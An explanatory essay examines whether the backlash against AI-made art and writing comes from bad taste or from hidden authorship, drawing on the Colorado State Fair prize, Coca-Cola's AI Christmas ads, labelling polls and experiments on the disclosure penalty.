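# The Backlash Against AI in Art and Writing: Bad Taste or Hidden Authorship?

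## The dispute and the two main explanations of it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt, usually a few lines of ordinary language. The underlying programs, called generative models, learn from very large collections of existing work. A language model learns from books and web pages how texts tend to continue. An image generator learns from captioned pictures how to turn random visual noise, step by step, into a picture that fits the prompt. A novelist can ask for a plot outline, a tighter version of one paragraph or a whole chapter, and an illustrator can ask for a background, fifty variants of a sketch or the finished picture. Since 2022, when capable image generators reached the general public, many readers, viewers and working artists have objected, often fiercely, to the use of these tools in art and writing. Some say the work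 is bad, and others say its makers hide where it came from.

### Terms

A work, or part of one, is AI-generated if a generative model produced its words, images or sounds. It is AI-assisted if a person made it and used a model for some tasks, such as finding ideas, drafting or editing. The difference is one of degree, and the record industry has recently tried to set a boundary. In July 2026 a group of trade bodies, unions and campaigners announced voluntary labels for individual tracks in IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026). ARIA, the Australian record industry's association, counts a track as AI-generated if a model supplied all or the main part of its creative elements, and an AI lead vocal is enough. On an AI-assisted track, people perform the lead vocal and the primary instruments, and a model supplies some of the other expressive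 elements. Smithsonian magazine describes one design for the labels, with a capital "AI" for AI-generated tracks and a lower-case "ai" for AI-assisted ones.

The boundary for AI use is harder to find in a book than in a song, because prose has no equivalent of a lead vocal. A March 2026 essay in the online magazine Public Seminar begins with the cases writers worry about: spell check, grammar, image captions, and smoothing the transitions between paragraphs.

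Disclosure means that the maker or publisher tells the audience about the AI use, before or when presenting the work. Passing off means presenting AI-generated work as human work, either through a false statement or by staying silent when the audience assumes a human author. Silence matters because readers take it for granted that a person wrote a novel, and hardly any novel includes a statement to that effect. When a maker says nothing, people who suspect AI use often turn to an AI detector, software such as Pangram that estimates whether a language model produced a text. A detector examines only the finished text, so its result is an estimate and not a record of what the writer did.

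"Slop" is a derogatory term for AI-generated material, usually mass-produced, that people see as low in effort, quality or meaning. Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society both named it word of the year for 2025. Some people apply it to any AI-generated image, good or bad, so a comment thread full of the word is weak evidence that the commenters' objection is a matter of taste.

### Jason Allen's picture at the Colorado State Fair

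The dispute became widely known in the late summer of 2022, when an image made with AI won the $300 first prize for emerging artists in the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair. Jason M. Allen, who ran a small tabletop games company in Colorado, made the image, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, with Midjourney, a program that turns typed descriptions into images. According to Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition*, he began with the idea of a Victorian-style woman in a frilly dress and a space helmet, then spent more than 80 hours adjusting his prompts and generated 900 images. He enhanced his favourite with a second AI program and had a local shop print it on canvas.

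Roose (2022) reports in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy* that Allen submitted the picture under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". Olga Robak, a spokeswoman for the state department that oversees the fair, said this was adequate disclosure. The category's rules allowed any artistic practice that used digital technology. The two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, but both later told Robak they would have given Allen the prize even if they had known. One of them, the artist and writer Dagny McKinley, told Hyperallergic that the picture "makes you want to sit with it for a while".

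Then Allen posted his win in an online Midjourney chat, and a screenshot spread to Twitter, where one angry post about it drew almost 90,000 likes. Some commenters thought it absurd to claim to be an artist for generating a picture. Another wrote that everything in it was "very literally stolen off a bunch of artists' work". (Allen told Hyperallergic that he had drawn on the work of more than 700 artists, living and dead.) Others feared for their income. RJ Palmer, a digital artist, had tweeted about the new image generators that same month: "This thing wants our jobs". None of the complaints that Roose and Hyperallergic quote criticizes how the picture looks.

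Allen told Roose that he had broken no rule and that artists should direct their anger at companies that replace people with AI tools. The fair agreed that he had broken no rule, but from 2023 it required entrants to disclose any use of an AI generator. Allen called this requirement a "discriminatory mark", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023). That year 19 of the 55 digital entries used AI. One of them took third prize in the professional division, while artists who had not used AI won both divisions. The judges may have marked the AI entries down because of the disclosure, or they may simply have liked them less.

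A separate argument over whether Allen owns the picture has lasted much longer. The US Copyright Office refused in 2023 to register the whole image because Midjourney had generated too much of it. Allen's lawsuit was still pending in a Colorado federal court when the law firm Faegre Drinker discussed it in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

### Bad taste or hidden authorship

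On the taste explanation, people object to AI work because it is generic, lifeless and made with little effort. Ben Mauk, a journalist whom the Public Seminar essay quotes at length, holds a careful version of this view. He does not think that writing a book requires a soul. Metre and rhyme are patterns that models can reproduce in doggerel. Plots and dialogue are patterns too, but they are far more complicated, and as far as he can see, models cannot produce them unless a person is steering. He doubts that AI will ever produce creative work that thinking people want to spend time with, but he adds, "Prove me wrong!" A good enough story would answer this objection. Taste is only part of his case, though, because he also mentions moral and humanistic qualms that such a story would not resolve.

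The essayist who quotes him takes the other side. She replies that models can already tell a story unaided, and that each reader decides whether it is any good. She chooses a memoir partly by who wrote it, and she thinks that knowing how an artist works lets an audience calibrate its reading. So she wants makers to tell her about their use of AI, and asks "not to be tricked". On this explanation, the offence is passing off AI work as human work. She also argues that shaming writers who use AI probably makes more of them hide it.

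Her view is mixed too. She finds it gross to generate one's memoir with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and grosser to lie about it. Disclosure would remove only the second complaint. She would also still prefer, for now, to read books written largely by people, and a label would help her avoid the rest.

Her position shows that "accepting" a work needs a definition before anyone can test the two explanations. A reader can decline to read a book, or criticise it harshly, without thinking that its author did anything wrong. Here, accepting an AI work means treating it like a human work of the same quality. People may give it a bad review, but they do not call its existence an offence, accuse its maker of cheating or demand its withdrawal.

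If the backlash is about taste, people should accept good AI work whether or not its maker disclosed the AI. Readers who admired a story should not mind learning that a model wrote it, because the story has not changed. If the backlash is about hidden authorship, people should accept disclosed AI work even when it is poor. An ugly picture labeled as AI-made should get a bad review but cause no scandal, while a beautiful one whose maker didn't disclose the AI should cause an uproar once someone finds out.

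### The grid of quality and disclosure

Quality and disclosure can vary independently, which gives four kinds of case. The table shows what each explanation predicts for them.

| | AI use disclosed | AI use hidden, then exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Good work** | Taste: people accept it. Hidden authorship: people accept it. | Taste: people accept it. Hidden authorship: people object. |
| **Poor work** | Taste: people object. Hidden authorship: people accept it. | Taste: people object. Hidden authorship: people object. |

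The two explanations make opposite predictions about good work whose makers hid their use of AI and poor work whose makers disclosed it, so these cases can test one against the other. Poor work with hidden AI doesn't help distinguish them, because both predict anger. Both also predict that people will accept good work with disclosed AI, so if people still object to it, something else is bothering them.

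Placing real cases on the grid takes care. The safest evidence of quality comes from people who did not yet know about the AI, such as prize juries, early reviewers, or participants in a blind judgement, in which people rate a work without knowing who or what made it. Anyone who calls a picture ugly after learning its origin may be reacting to the origin rather than to how the picture looks. The right-hand column is also unavoidably incomplete. Hidden AI use becomes a public case only through exposure, when someone other than the maker reveals it, so the column omits works that readers enjoyed without ever finding out.

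Allen's picture is hard to classify. The judges thought it good before they knew how he had made it, so it counts as good work, but it is less clear whether he had disclosed his use of AI. He had named his tool, but the name meant nothing to judges who had never heard of Midjourney. Their assurance that knowing would have made no difference is only weak evidence for either explanation, since they gave it after the event and through a spokeswoman. The reaction on Twitter is stronger evidence. The post that started it described the picture as AI-generated, so nobody had deceived the people who responded, yet they were furious about a picture that the judges had admired. Some were angry on behalf of the other contestants, and this complaint about fair competition comes close to the hidden-authorship view. The charges of theft and lost jobs fit neither explanation.

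Paul Henry Smith, who defends AI use, thinks critics have made it impossible for any AI work to pass. In *The Great AI Sin*, a 2026 essay in The Generative Gazette, he writes that they treat poor AI work as proof that the technology debases creation, but "if the work was good, AI had counterfeited creation." In his view, the real argument is about who counts as a creator, which would explain objections in all four boxes. But Smith treats the critics as a single group. If some people care only about quality and others only about honesty, every box except good, disclosed work will draw complaints, even if each person is consistent. To tell whether individual critics are inconsistent or just disagree with each other, we need evidence of how the same people, or comparable groups, judge the same work under different labels.

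### Polls on labelling

Most people say they want AI-generated content to be labeled. In February and March 2026, the media intelligence firm Meltwater and the research group YouGov surveyed 9,869 adults in seven countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Angelo, in *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*, 86% said that brands should disclose their use of generative AI to create content. Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, a slightly older survey of 1,509 US adults, found that 71% supported mandatory labels and 6% opposed them, while the rest were neutral or unsure.

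Meltwater and YouGov asked about brands, and Verasight asked about AI content in general, a category that includes faked news footage, so neither question was specifically about art. Evidence on particular arts is more limited. In a YouGov survey from August 2025, 56% of Americans wanted to know before starting a book whether its author had used AI, according to a press release from Black Château Enterprises (2025), a publicity firm that collaborated on the survey. Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* reports that 49% of US video game players wanted full disclosure of where developers had used AI, 31% would accept a general statement, and only 3% thought disclosure unnecessary.

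People who find AI pictures ugly have just as good a reason to want them labelled, so they can scroll past them, as people who object to hidden authorship. The demand for labels therefore doesn't favor the hidden-authorship explanation.

Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports a June 2025 survey that asked 5,023 US adults to imagine seeing a painting they really liked and later finding out that AI had made it. Of these adults, 49% said they would like the painting less and 48% said their view would not change. For a song, the figures were 38% and 58%. Among adults under 30, 66% said they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over.

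If taste alone explained people's reactions, nearly everyone should have answered "no change", because the question assumes that the painting is good, but about half did. The other half could be reacting to the late discovery or to the fact that a machine made the painting, and the question does not separate the two. The answers also reflect what people expect to feel, which may differ from what they feel in front of a picture.

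### Objections that neither explanation covers

In *On the Ethics of Using GenAI in Creative Practices*, Hannah Liuzzo, a musician, and Diana Walsh, a visual artist who also works in data science, list five complaints they kept hearing in conversations with other creative people: damage to the environment, lost jobs, exploitation of artists' work, laziness and bad art. The list is informal, but only one of the complaints concerns quality, and none concerns concealment.

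Four objections apply no matter how good a work is or how openly its maker discloses the use of AI. The contamination objection is that any contact with AI spoils a whole work, even if the AI part is small or the makers later remove it. The consent objection is that developers trained their models on artists' work without permission or payment. The livelihood objection is that the models take paid work away from people who make art. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* indicates that many writers consider this a real prospect. The environmental objection is that data centres use too much electricity and water. Liuzzo and Walsh reply that painting also depends on mining, worldwide shipping, hazardous chemicals and climate-controlled storage.

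## Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements: openly AI-made and called ugly

Coca-Cola said openly that it had used AI to make its 2024 and 2025 Christmas advertisements, and critics still called them ugly. The advertisements look like a clear example of poor work with disclosed AI. Only the taste explanation predicts that people would object to such work.

### How Coca-Cola made the films

Coca-Cola first showed "Holidays Are Coming", a commercial in which a convoy of red trucks drives through the snow, in 1995 and has brought it back every Christmas since. For 2024 it had three AI studios, Secret Level, Silverside AI and Wild Card, each make a new version. According to The Decoder, the studios mainly used models from Leonardo, Luma and Runway to generate images and short video clips. Vadukul's *Coca-Cola’s Holiday Ads Trade the ‘Real Thing’ for Generative AI* describes squirrels and rabbits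 peeking out at the trucks and Santa handing a man a cold bottle. Small text near the start of the film read "Created with Real Magic AI". The text was easy to miss, according to MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad*, but Coca-Cola also publicly announced its use of AI.

Artists and advertising people complained about truck wheels that didn't turn and people with plastic-looking faces, according to Newser's *Coca-Cola Doubles Down on AI Holiday Ads* (2025). Others called the commercial a "creepy dystopian nightmare" and "garbage" (West Virginia University, 2024), and one of the top YouTube comments called it soulless. Coca-Cola then hid the YouTube comments.

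The company remade the film with AI again in 2025, working with Secret Level and Silverside. Mondal (2025) reports in *AI is a force multiplier, says Coca-Cola’s Pratik Thakar amid holiday-ad backlash* that five specialists refined 70,000 clips in 30 days, using the video generators Sora, Veo 3 and Luma AI. In Coca-Cola's *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025), Thakar, the company's head of generative AI, describes marking up images to guide the models, much as a director gives notes. He adds that people led the creative work and that human musicians played and sang the soundtrack. The films still count as AI-generated because models produced the pictures.

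The wheels now turned and animals had replaced most of the people, but critics found new faults. Creative Bloq's *Coca-Cola's AI ad just ruined Christmas... again* points out that the trucks change from one shot to the next and that one fireplace has no opening into the chimney. Jess Weatherbed of the Verge, quoted by Newser, said the film switched between realism and cartoon, and that its polar bears and sloth moved like flat pictures.

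Coca-Cola did not apologise. Islam ElDessouky, its vice president for creative strategy, told Food Dive that the film was "one of our top-tested ads in history, period". He said audiences respond to the story and don't necessarily look at the technology behind it.

### Did ordinary viewers dislike them?

The test scores come from System1, a company that sells advertisers a test that measures the emotional responses of a panel of viewers and uses them to predict sales. The 2024 film got 5.9 stars, the maximum rating. MediaPost reports that System1 had not told the panel that the film was made with AI. Contempt was the only negative emotion, and 3% of viewers felt it. One of them wrote that the advertisement looked AI-generated.

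The 2025 film also scored 5.9. System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* says that a few viewers criticised the AI but the vast majority simply enjoyed a charming cartoon about animals and trucks.

These scores show that most of the panel did not share the critics' dislike, but they are a poor measure of the quality of the AI work. The 1995 original had also scored 5.9, and because all three films reached the top of the scale, their scores cannot be used to tell which is better. Viewers may also have been responding to a song and a convoy they had loved for decades, and some may not have noticed that they were watching a remake.

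Younger viewers reacted very differently. System1's *4 Festive Themes from 2025* gives the 2025 film 2.2 stars among Gen Z men and 2.5 among Gen Z women, without saying how many of them it tested. Their most prominent complaint was that the film was AI-generated, and some said that brands should be paying "actual artists". This fits the Pew survey, in which young adults were also the most put off by AI. These results don't show whether young people see faults that older people miss, or whether they mark the film down because they recognise it as AI-made.

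The panel's scores also make the case harder to place on the grid. If the panel is right, the films were good work, and neither explanation accounts for the anger. Yet the sliding wheels and the blocked fireplace are mistakes that anyone can check. The films were enjoyable but badly made in places, so a critic who hated them and a viewer who gave them top marks could both be honestly reporting what they saw.

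### McDonald's and the 2026 campaign

In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-generated Christmas film within days of releasing it, while Coca-Cola left its own running. The difference may have more to do with the films' messages and the public's goodwill than with how well either company used AI. The joke of the McDonald's film was that Christmas is the most terrible time of the year and a McDonald's is a good place to hide from it, so viewers could dislike the message as well as the pictures. Coca-Cola had a cheerful story and thirty years of goodwill. System1 similarly argues that established brands can experiment with AI at less risk than brands people do not yet feel attached to.

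Coca-Cola changed course in 2026 with a new Christmas commercial, "Enjoy Joy", which shows family and friends at seasonal gatherings. The Spanish trade publication Reason Why reports in *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) that the company did without AI after a lukewarm public response to the earlier films. In *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, Kelly (2026) also links the change to the backlash. Coca-Cola itself gave no such reason, and its announcement of the campaign, *It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), doesn't mention AI. The company had not given up on the technology. Six weeks earlier, its Fanta brand had an AI Halloween advertisement, which Foley (2026) attacked in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show*.

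### The case that AI work is in bad taste

Visible errors are the easiest part of the taste argument to check. A video model generates clips that look plausible on their own, but a truck may change shape from one clip to the next. Editors can reject the worst clips or cut quickly between shots, as Creative Bloq suspects Coca-Cola's team did.

Critics also complain that AI work all looks the same. Models learn from existing pictures, so their output tends towards what is typical. The video essayist Thomas Flight develops this idea in *Why AI "Art" Feels So Wrong*, using the writer J. F. Martel's contrast between art and "consensus", the world of habit and received ideas in which everything seems already mapped out. Flight argues that a model can only reproduce that consensus, because it works by statistical prediction. Creative Bloq made the same complaint about the 2025 film when it described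 it as a cheap approximation of *Madagascar*. In a Christmas commercial, though, familiarity is much of the appeal. System1 attributes the high scores to the familiar trucks, music and Santa.

Flight mainly objects that a model has no experience to express. He values Edward Hopper's paintings of solitary people because they let him see how Hopper saw the world. A model can imitate the look of loneliness but has never been lonely. Flight says an AI cave painting would lack something even if it got every detail right.

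One answer is that the people using the model supply the intention. Coca-Cola's team chose the story, directed the shots and threw out the clips it didn't want. Flight replies that a prompt only describes a result and leaves something else to attempt it, whereas an artist expresses a view of life through thousands of small choices while making the work. The production figures partly support him. If five people really worked through 70,000 clips in 30 days, each handled about 470 a day, which leaves little time to think about any one clip.

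But this argument doesn't explain why an AI commercial should be worse than any other commercial. Flight follows Martel in separating art from "artifice", meaning images made to inform people or to get them to do something. He counts as artifice a Fendi fashion campaign that Karl Lagerfeld photographed in the style of Hopper, although he likes the pictures. The 1995 Coca-Cola film was also artifice by that standard.

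The charge of kitsch goes further, because it applies to the audience's enjoyment as well as to the work. Seth Davis, who is writing a dissertation on the technological singularity, makes this charge in *On AI Kitsch* (2026). He begins with bad illustrations: a world map with Ireland labeled "AFRICA", flowcharts that don't connect, writing in letters that don't exist. Davis says he keeps finding AI art proudly presented as AI-made and people who insist that they admire it, although people usually assume that whoever used such pictures was lazy or hoped nobody would notice.

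He defines kitsch as bad art that people enjoy either ironically or because it confirms a comforting view of the world. Following the philosopher Denis Dutton, he says that kitsch flatters its audience's self-image. He argues that AI kitsch teaches people to see generative AI as good, along with Silicon Valley and the men who run it. His example is a 2023 conference on AI and ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, where the organisers had filled the hall with paintings by a robot called FRIDA, in expensive gilt frames. He thought the paintings were sloppy, though the frames presented them as masterpieces.

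High test scores do not refute Davis's charge of kitsch. If kitsch is bad art that people enjoy, he would expect a sentimental film about Santa to score well, as this one did with 5.9 stars. But the charge fits the 1995 film about as well, since it had the same trucks, sentiment and score. Davis sets AI kitsch apart by what it celebrates, which is a political objection as much as an aesthetic one. He also exempts high-quality work that people make with machines using time and expertise, so better work could answer part of his complaint. This exemption puts him closer to the taste explanation than someone who rejects all AI art.

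### What happens when the work improves

The errors are already getting rarer. The wheels on Coca-Cola's trucks turned in the 2025 advertisement, unlike in the 2024 one, although the team partly avoided strange-looking people by using animals. Video models will keep improving, and people shown unlabeled still pictures sometimes prefer the AI ones. Objections based on warped hands and changing trucks will therefore apply to less and less AI work.

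Some critics disliked the better film just as much. TechRadar's *Coca-Cola faces backlash again for missing the spirit of the holidays* (2025) acknowledges the improved visuals but finds the film lacking in emotional warmth. PetaPixel's *Generative AI Is Here to Ruin Christmas* (2025) suggests that its greater realism may make it more discomforting. These could be sincere judgements of taste, since a technically perfect film can be cold. But if critics object to AI whether the pictures get worse or better, something other than the pictures probably explains part of the reaction.

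Sarah Hromack offers one explanation in *Haute Slop*. Fine art and luxury fashion, she writes, both rest on the idea that value comes from human labour, which the artist's signature and the couturier's stitch certify. An AI image lacks that labour however good it looks. Hromack doesn't think this justifies rejecting AI altogether, and she compares such rejection to how the art world at first overlooked video and the internet.

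In *AI Could Have Written This*, Advait Sarkar (2025) gives a less flattering explanation. He uses "AI shaming" for put-downs that range from condemning someone for using AI to telling a person who hasn't used it that their work reads like a machine's. The attacks on Coca-Cola's films are mostly what he calls "hard blaming", in which critics know that a work involved AI and blame the AI for its faults. Sarkar accepts that the usual justifications, including poor quality, lack of creativity and lost jobs, may be true, but he argues that they hide a deeper motive that the critics may not be aware of.

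That motive is class anxiety. Professional writers, designers and analysts have spent years acquiring skills and manners that keep other people out. AI lets outsiders without that education do passable versions of the same work. Sarkar argues that professionals defend the boundary around their class by shaming AI users, much as scientists protect their standing by calling rivals pseudoscientists.

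Sarkar's theory helps explain why professionals were so prominent among Coca-Cola's critics while the test panel was content. Otherwise it fits this case badly, because the target was one of the world's biggest advertisers, not an outsider trying to enter a profession. One of Sarkar's own examples also fits the theory poorly. A commentator who attacked Jason Allen's claim to copyright in his AI picture was defending a skill they admitted they didn't have, after two years of art courses that had barely helped. Even if professionals do feel threatened, their motives don't affect whether a truck in the ad changes shape between shots.

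### The jobs behind the pictures

Sarkar separates class anxiety from the simpler fear of losing work, which was widespread in the reaction to Coca-Cola's advertisements. In a post quoted by Creative Bloq, one person joked that the drink is red because it contains "the blood of out-of-work artists". Illustrators, animators and writers said that the brand was replacing jobs, and the illustrator Karla Ortiz called for a boycott, according to *Holiday Coke ad creator defends AI animation* (2025). Because this complaint was about jobs, a better-looking film would not have answered it.

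The studio's own figures support the worry. Jason Zada, the founder of Secret Level, roughly guessed that the 2025 film took 20 people, while a conventional production would have needed 50. Coca-Cola's marketing chief, Manolo Arroyo, said the work took about a month instead of a year. According to Newser, Zada's answer is that companies may use the smaller teams to make more advertisements. They would have to make two and a half times as many to employ the same number of people, and more than that if each job is also much shorter.

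In Muse by Clios' *Coca-Cola's AI-Driven Holiday Campaign Courts Controversy*, P.J. Pereira of Silverside made the related argument that AI saves good ideas that would otherwise have been dropped for lack of money. This is more convincing for a small company that could never have afforded animators than for Coca-Cola, which could. In *AI and Advertising*, from Georgetown's Center for Business and Public Policy, policy scholar Tim DeStefano expects that new kinds of jobs will eventually outweigh the losses, as they usually have with new technologies. He may be right about the total, but an animator who loses work this year may not get one of the new jobs.

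The same post often complains about both looks and jobs, but as the technology improves, the complaint about looks weakens and the one about jobs grows stronger. A beautiful AI film made in a month threatens animators much more than an ugly one, which poses little threat because clients who see it may go back to hiring animators. Disclosing the use of AI doesn't help an animator who has already lost a commission to it.

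## The same story under two labels: experiments on disclosure

Most of Coca-Cola's critics already knew that AI had made the films, so their comments cannot show how much of their dislike came from the pictures and how much from knowing that AI was involved. Researchers have separated these two causes by giving different people the same story and telling them different things about who wrote it.

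### How the experiments work

The researchers choose a text, usually a poem or a very short story, and randomly divide participants into two groups. They tell one group that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. Everyone reads the same text and rates it, often from 1 to 7, on measures such as creativity and enjoyment. The researchers then compare the two groups' average ratings.

Random assignment makes people who hate AI, or who love poetry, about equally likely to end up in either group. Both groups read the same words, so if their average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what they believed about the author. When the group told that AI wrote the text gives the lower ratings, the gap is the disclosure penalty. Each participant usually sees only one label, which makes it harder to guess what the study is about.

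Most of these experiments involve a lie. If ChatGPT wrote the story, the researchers deceive the readers who get the human label. Readers who get the AI label know the truth before they start, as they would with an honest notice on a book's cover, so they have no reason to feel tricked. Since both groups read the same story, the taste explanation predicts that they will rate it the same.

### The size of the penalty

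*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports by far the largest set of experiments, 16 in total with 27,491 participants. The three management researchers ran them between March 2023 and June 2024. They preregistered every experiment, filing a plan before collecting the data, which left them less freedom to search for a striking result afterwards. Most of the texts were poems and stories they had generated with ChatGPT.

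The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a release from Justin Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

Suppose a story averages 5.00 out of 7 when readers think a person wrote it. A 6.2% fall would lower that to about 4.69, which is still well above 4, the middle of the scale.

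Cohen's d measures the size of the fall relative to how widely individual ratings spread, by dividing the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation. Here it is 0.24, which researchers usually call small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who believed the author was human will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect.

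The choice of text can matter more than the label. In one of the 16 experiments, Raj and colleagues presented the same unhappy subject as a prose story and as a poem. Readers who thought a person had written the text rated their enjoyment of the prose at 4.94 and the poem at 4.16. The AI label lowered each score by about a third of a point, less than half the gap between the prose and the poem.

The same team's earlier results were more mixed. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) gave 1,383 people short ChatGPT texts about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa, half of them factual and half fictional. The label made no meaningful difference to the ratings. In a second experiment, it lowered the ratings of poems, mainly those in the first person, and the researchers suggested that readers object when a machine imitates human experience. The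 poetry experiment became the first of the later 16 experiments. The researchers left out the experiment with factual and fictional texts as a pilot because it included non-fiction, and they report that adding it back hardly changes the overall result.

A smaller study, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), also found no reliable penalty. It used two stories of about 200 words that Claude had written. Some participants were told the author was J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", some were told it was Claude, and others were given no author. The average ratings were 4.72 for the human label, 4.52 for the AI label and 4.37 for no label, and differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

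This doesn't contradict the larger project. Todasco and Cesare had 254 usable participants, with only about 80 under each of the two author labels, and they say the study was too small to detect small effects. Going by their published averages and spreads, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.2 points in favour of the AI label to about 0.6 points against it. A fall of 0.31 is well inside that range. Detecting a fall that small with any confidence would take roughly 270 readers per label.

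Their study suggests that people may pay little attention to a label. Of the 300 people they recruited, 43 couldn't correctly say afterwards which author, if any, the page had named, although nearly all of those 43 had understood the story. The researchers excluded them. A real book's readers include people who overlook the label, so the average effect of a small label might be weaker there than in an experiment.

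### Attempts to remove it

In most of their 16 experiments, Raj and his colleagues looked for conditions that would eliminate the penalty.

They first varied the writing itself, comparing first-person and third-person narrators, verse and prose, and happy, unhappy and neutral subjects. They also replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots, since readers might not mind a machine writing about lives that no human has lived. In one experiment, the disclosure penalty was smaller for the alien stories. That difference disappeared when they tried again with new stories, and the penalty to creativity and quality ratings was larger for animal stories than for human ones.

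Changing the task made no difference either. Readers who were asked to judge a text as art penalised the AI label about as much as those asked to judge its coherence and objective quality.

The team then tried to change what people thought of AI by having some participants first read an article about the impressive emotional or cognitive abilities of AI systems. According to *The authenticity penalty*, the articles raised people's opinion of those abilities, but the penalty stayed the same. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait made the penalty larger in one experiment, but not in two repeats, the second of which described the AI in even more human terms.

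These failures suggest that readers don't mark the story down just because they assume AI is incompetent. If that were the whole reason, a higher opinion of AI should have helped at least a little. But the articles described AI's abilities in general, and a reader can believe that AI is clever and still expect it to write dull fiction.

The last experiment was a better test of the taste explanation. Raj and colleagues took five winning stories from the *Writer's Digest* short story competition, from 2018 to 2022, and told some readers that an AI had written them. The ratings still fell, by 0.39 points. The label can't have lowered these ratings by making readers look for real faults in ChatGPT's prose, because people wrote the stories. Readers may still have read less generously, or mistaken a human writer's habits for a machine's.

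The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) notes that Prolific users tend to be fairly comfortable with technology, so they may not represent the public. The data also stop in June 2024. The penalty held steady over those 15 months, but AI writing has become far better and far more common since then, and the penalty could have grown or shrunk.

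### Authenticity and effort

In eight of the experiments, the researchers also asked how authentic the writing seemed. Readers who saw the AI label found the same text less authentic, and those who found it less authentic liked it less. The researchers then used a statistical method called mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through authenticity. *The authenticity penalty* reports a total fall of 0.327 points, of which 0.292 went through authenticity. The remaining 0.034 was too small to tell apart from zero.

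The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't assign people a feeling of authenticity, so this result doesn't establish that the feeling caused the lower ratings. Someone who already likes a story less may rate it lower on everything, including authenticity. For many readers, "authentic" may also partly mean that a person wrote the story. If so, the analysis comes close to finding that readers rate AI writing lower because it is AI writing.

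The measure does seem to pick out something, because not every explanation the team tested worked. In two experiments they also measured identity threat, the feeling that AI endangers what makes people special, and it did not account for the penalty. This is some evidence against Sarkar's theory that people shame AI users to protect their own standing, but it is weak because Sarkar was writing about professionals and most of these readers were probably not professional writers.

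Effort is the other likely candidate. Todasco and Cesare asked participants to guess how long the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes under the human label and 6 minutes under the AI label, for the same 200 words. People who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew the author was an AI. But the guesses differed by a factor of more than 20 while the ratings differed by only 0.2 points, so the drop in perceived effort evidently reduced enjoyment at most slightly.

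Appel, Malecki and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers were less likely to become deeply absorbed in a story introduced as AI-generated. If that finding holds, the label changes how readers experience a story as well as how they rate it.

### When AI only helped

Most writers who use AI still do some of the work themselves, so the effect of disclosing partial help matters more in practice. Raj and colleagues told one group that an AI had written a story, another that a person had, and a third that a person had written it using an AI model. The third group judged it as harshly as the first. For the prize-winning stories, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.393 points and the label for joint work lowered them by 0.390.

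Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, were more specific about how AI had helped. They collected 407 short essays and stories. Some writers worked alone, some wrote a draft and had ChatGPT edit and polish it, and others had ChatGPT write the draft and then directed the revisions. A separate group of 786 people rated the pieces from one to five stars. About half the raters learned how the writer had used AI, and the rest learned nothing about it.

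Everything these raters were told was true, so the study compares the two options a writer has, disclosing how the text was written or saying nothing. Disclosing that ChatGPT had written the draft lowered the ratings of both essays and stories. Disclosing AI editing lowered the ratings of stories but made no significant difference to the ratings of essays. Telling readers that a writer had worked without AI did not noticeably raise the ratings.

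The two studies differ on how much a little help matters, perhaps because their disclosures were worded differently. "Using an AI model" could mean anything from fixing commas to generating every sentence, and readers may assume the latter. Li and colleagues told their raters exactly what ChatGPT had done. A writer who used it only for editing would probably do better to say so than to give a general notice about AI, though for fiction even that specific disclosure lowered ratings.

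The penalty depended on how confident raters were in their own writing. In Li and colleagues' study, the more confident half lowered their ratings by 0.26 stars for AI-drafted stories and 0.18 for AI-edited ones. The less confident half did not significantly change their ratings of either. This fits Sarkar's theory better than the results on identity threat do, because the people with a skill to defend judged more harshly. But they may also just know how much work a story takes and give less credit to someone who skipped it.

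Without disclosure, raters preferred the AI-drafted pieces to the unaided ones, and Li and colleagues note that the AI-drafted pieces might still score higher on average after the penalty for disclosure. The writers chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the ratings do not prove that the AI improved their work.

### Changing both the text and the label

The experiments so far use the same text and change only the label. A few others vary both, so they can show whether readers' taste conflicts with their opinion of the author.

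In a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. Three were by people and three by ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, and the researchers sometimes misinformed readers about the author. Readers rated the AI stories higher. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that this preference was especially strong when readers wrongly believed that a person had written the AI stories. However, the study used only six stories, and three better human ones might have reversed the higher ratings for AI.

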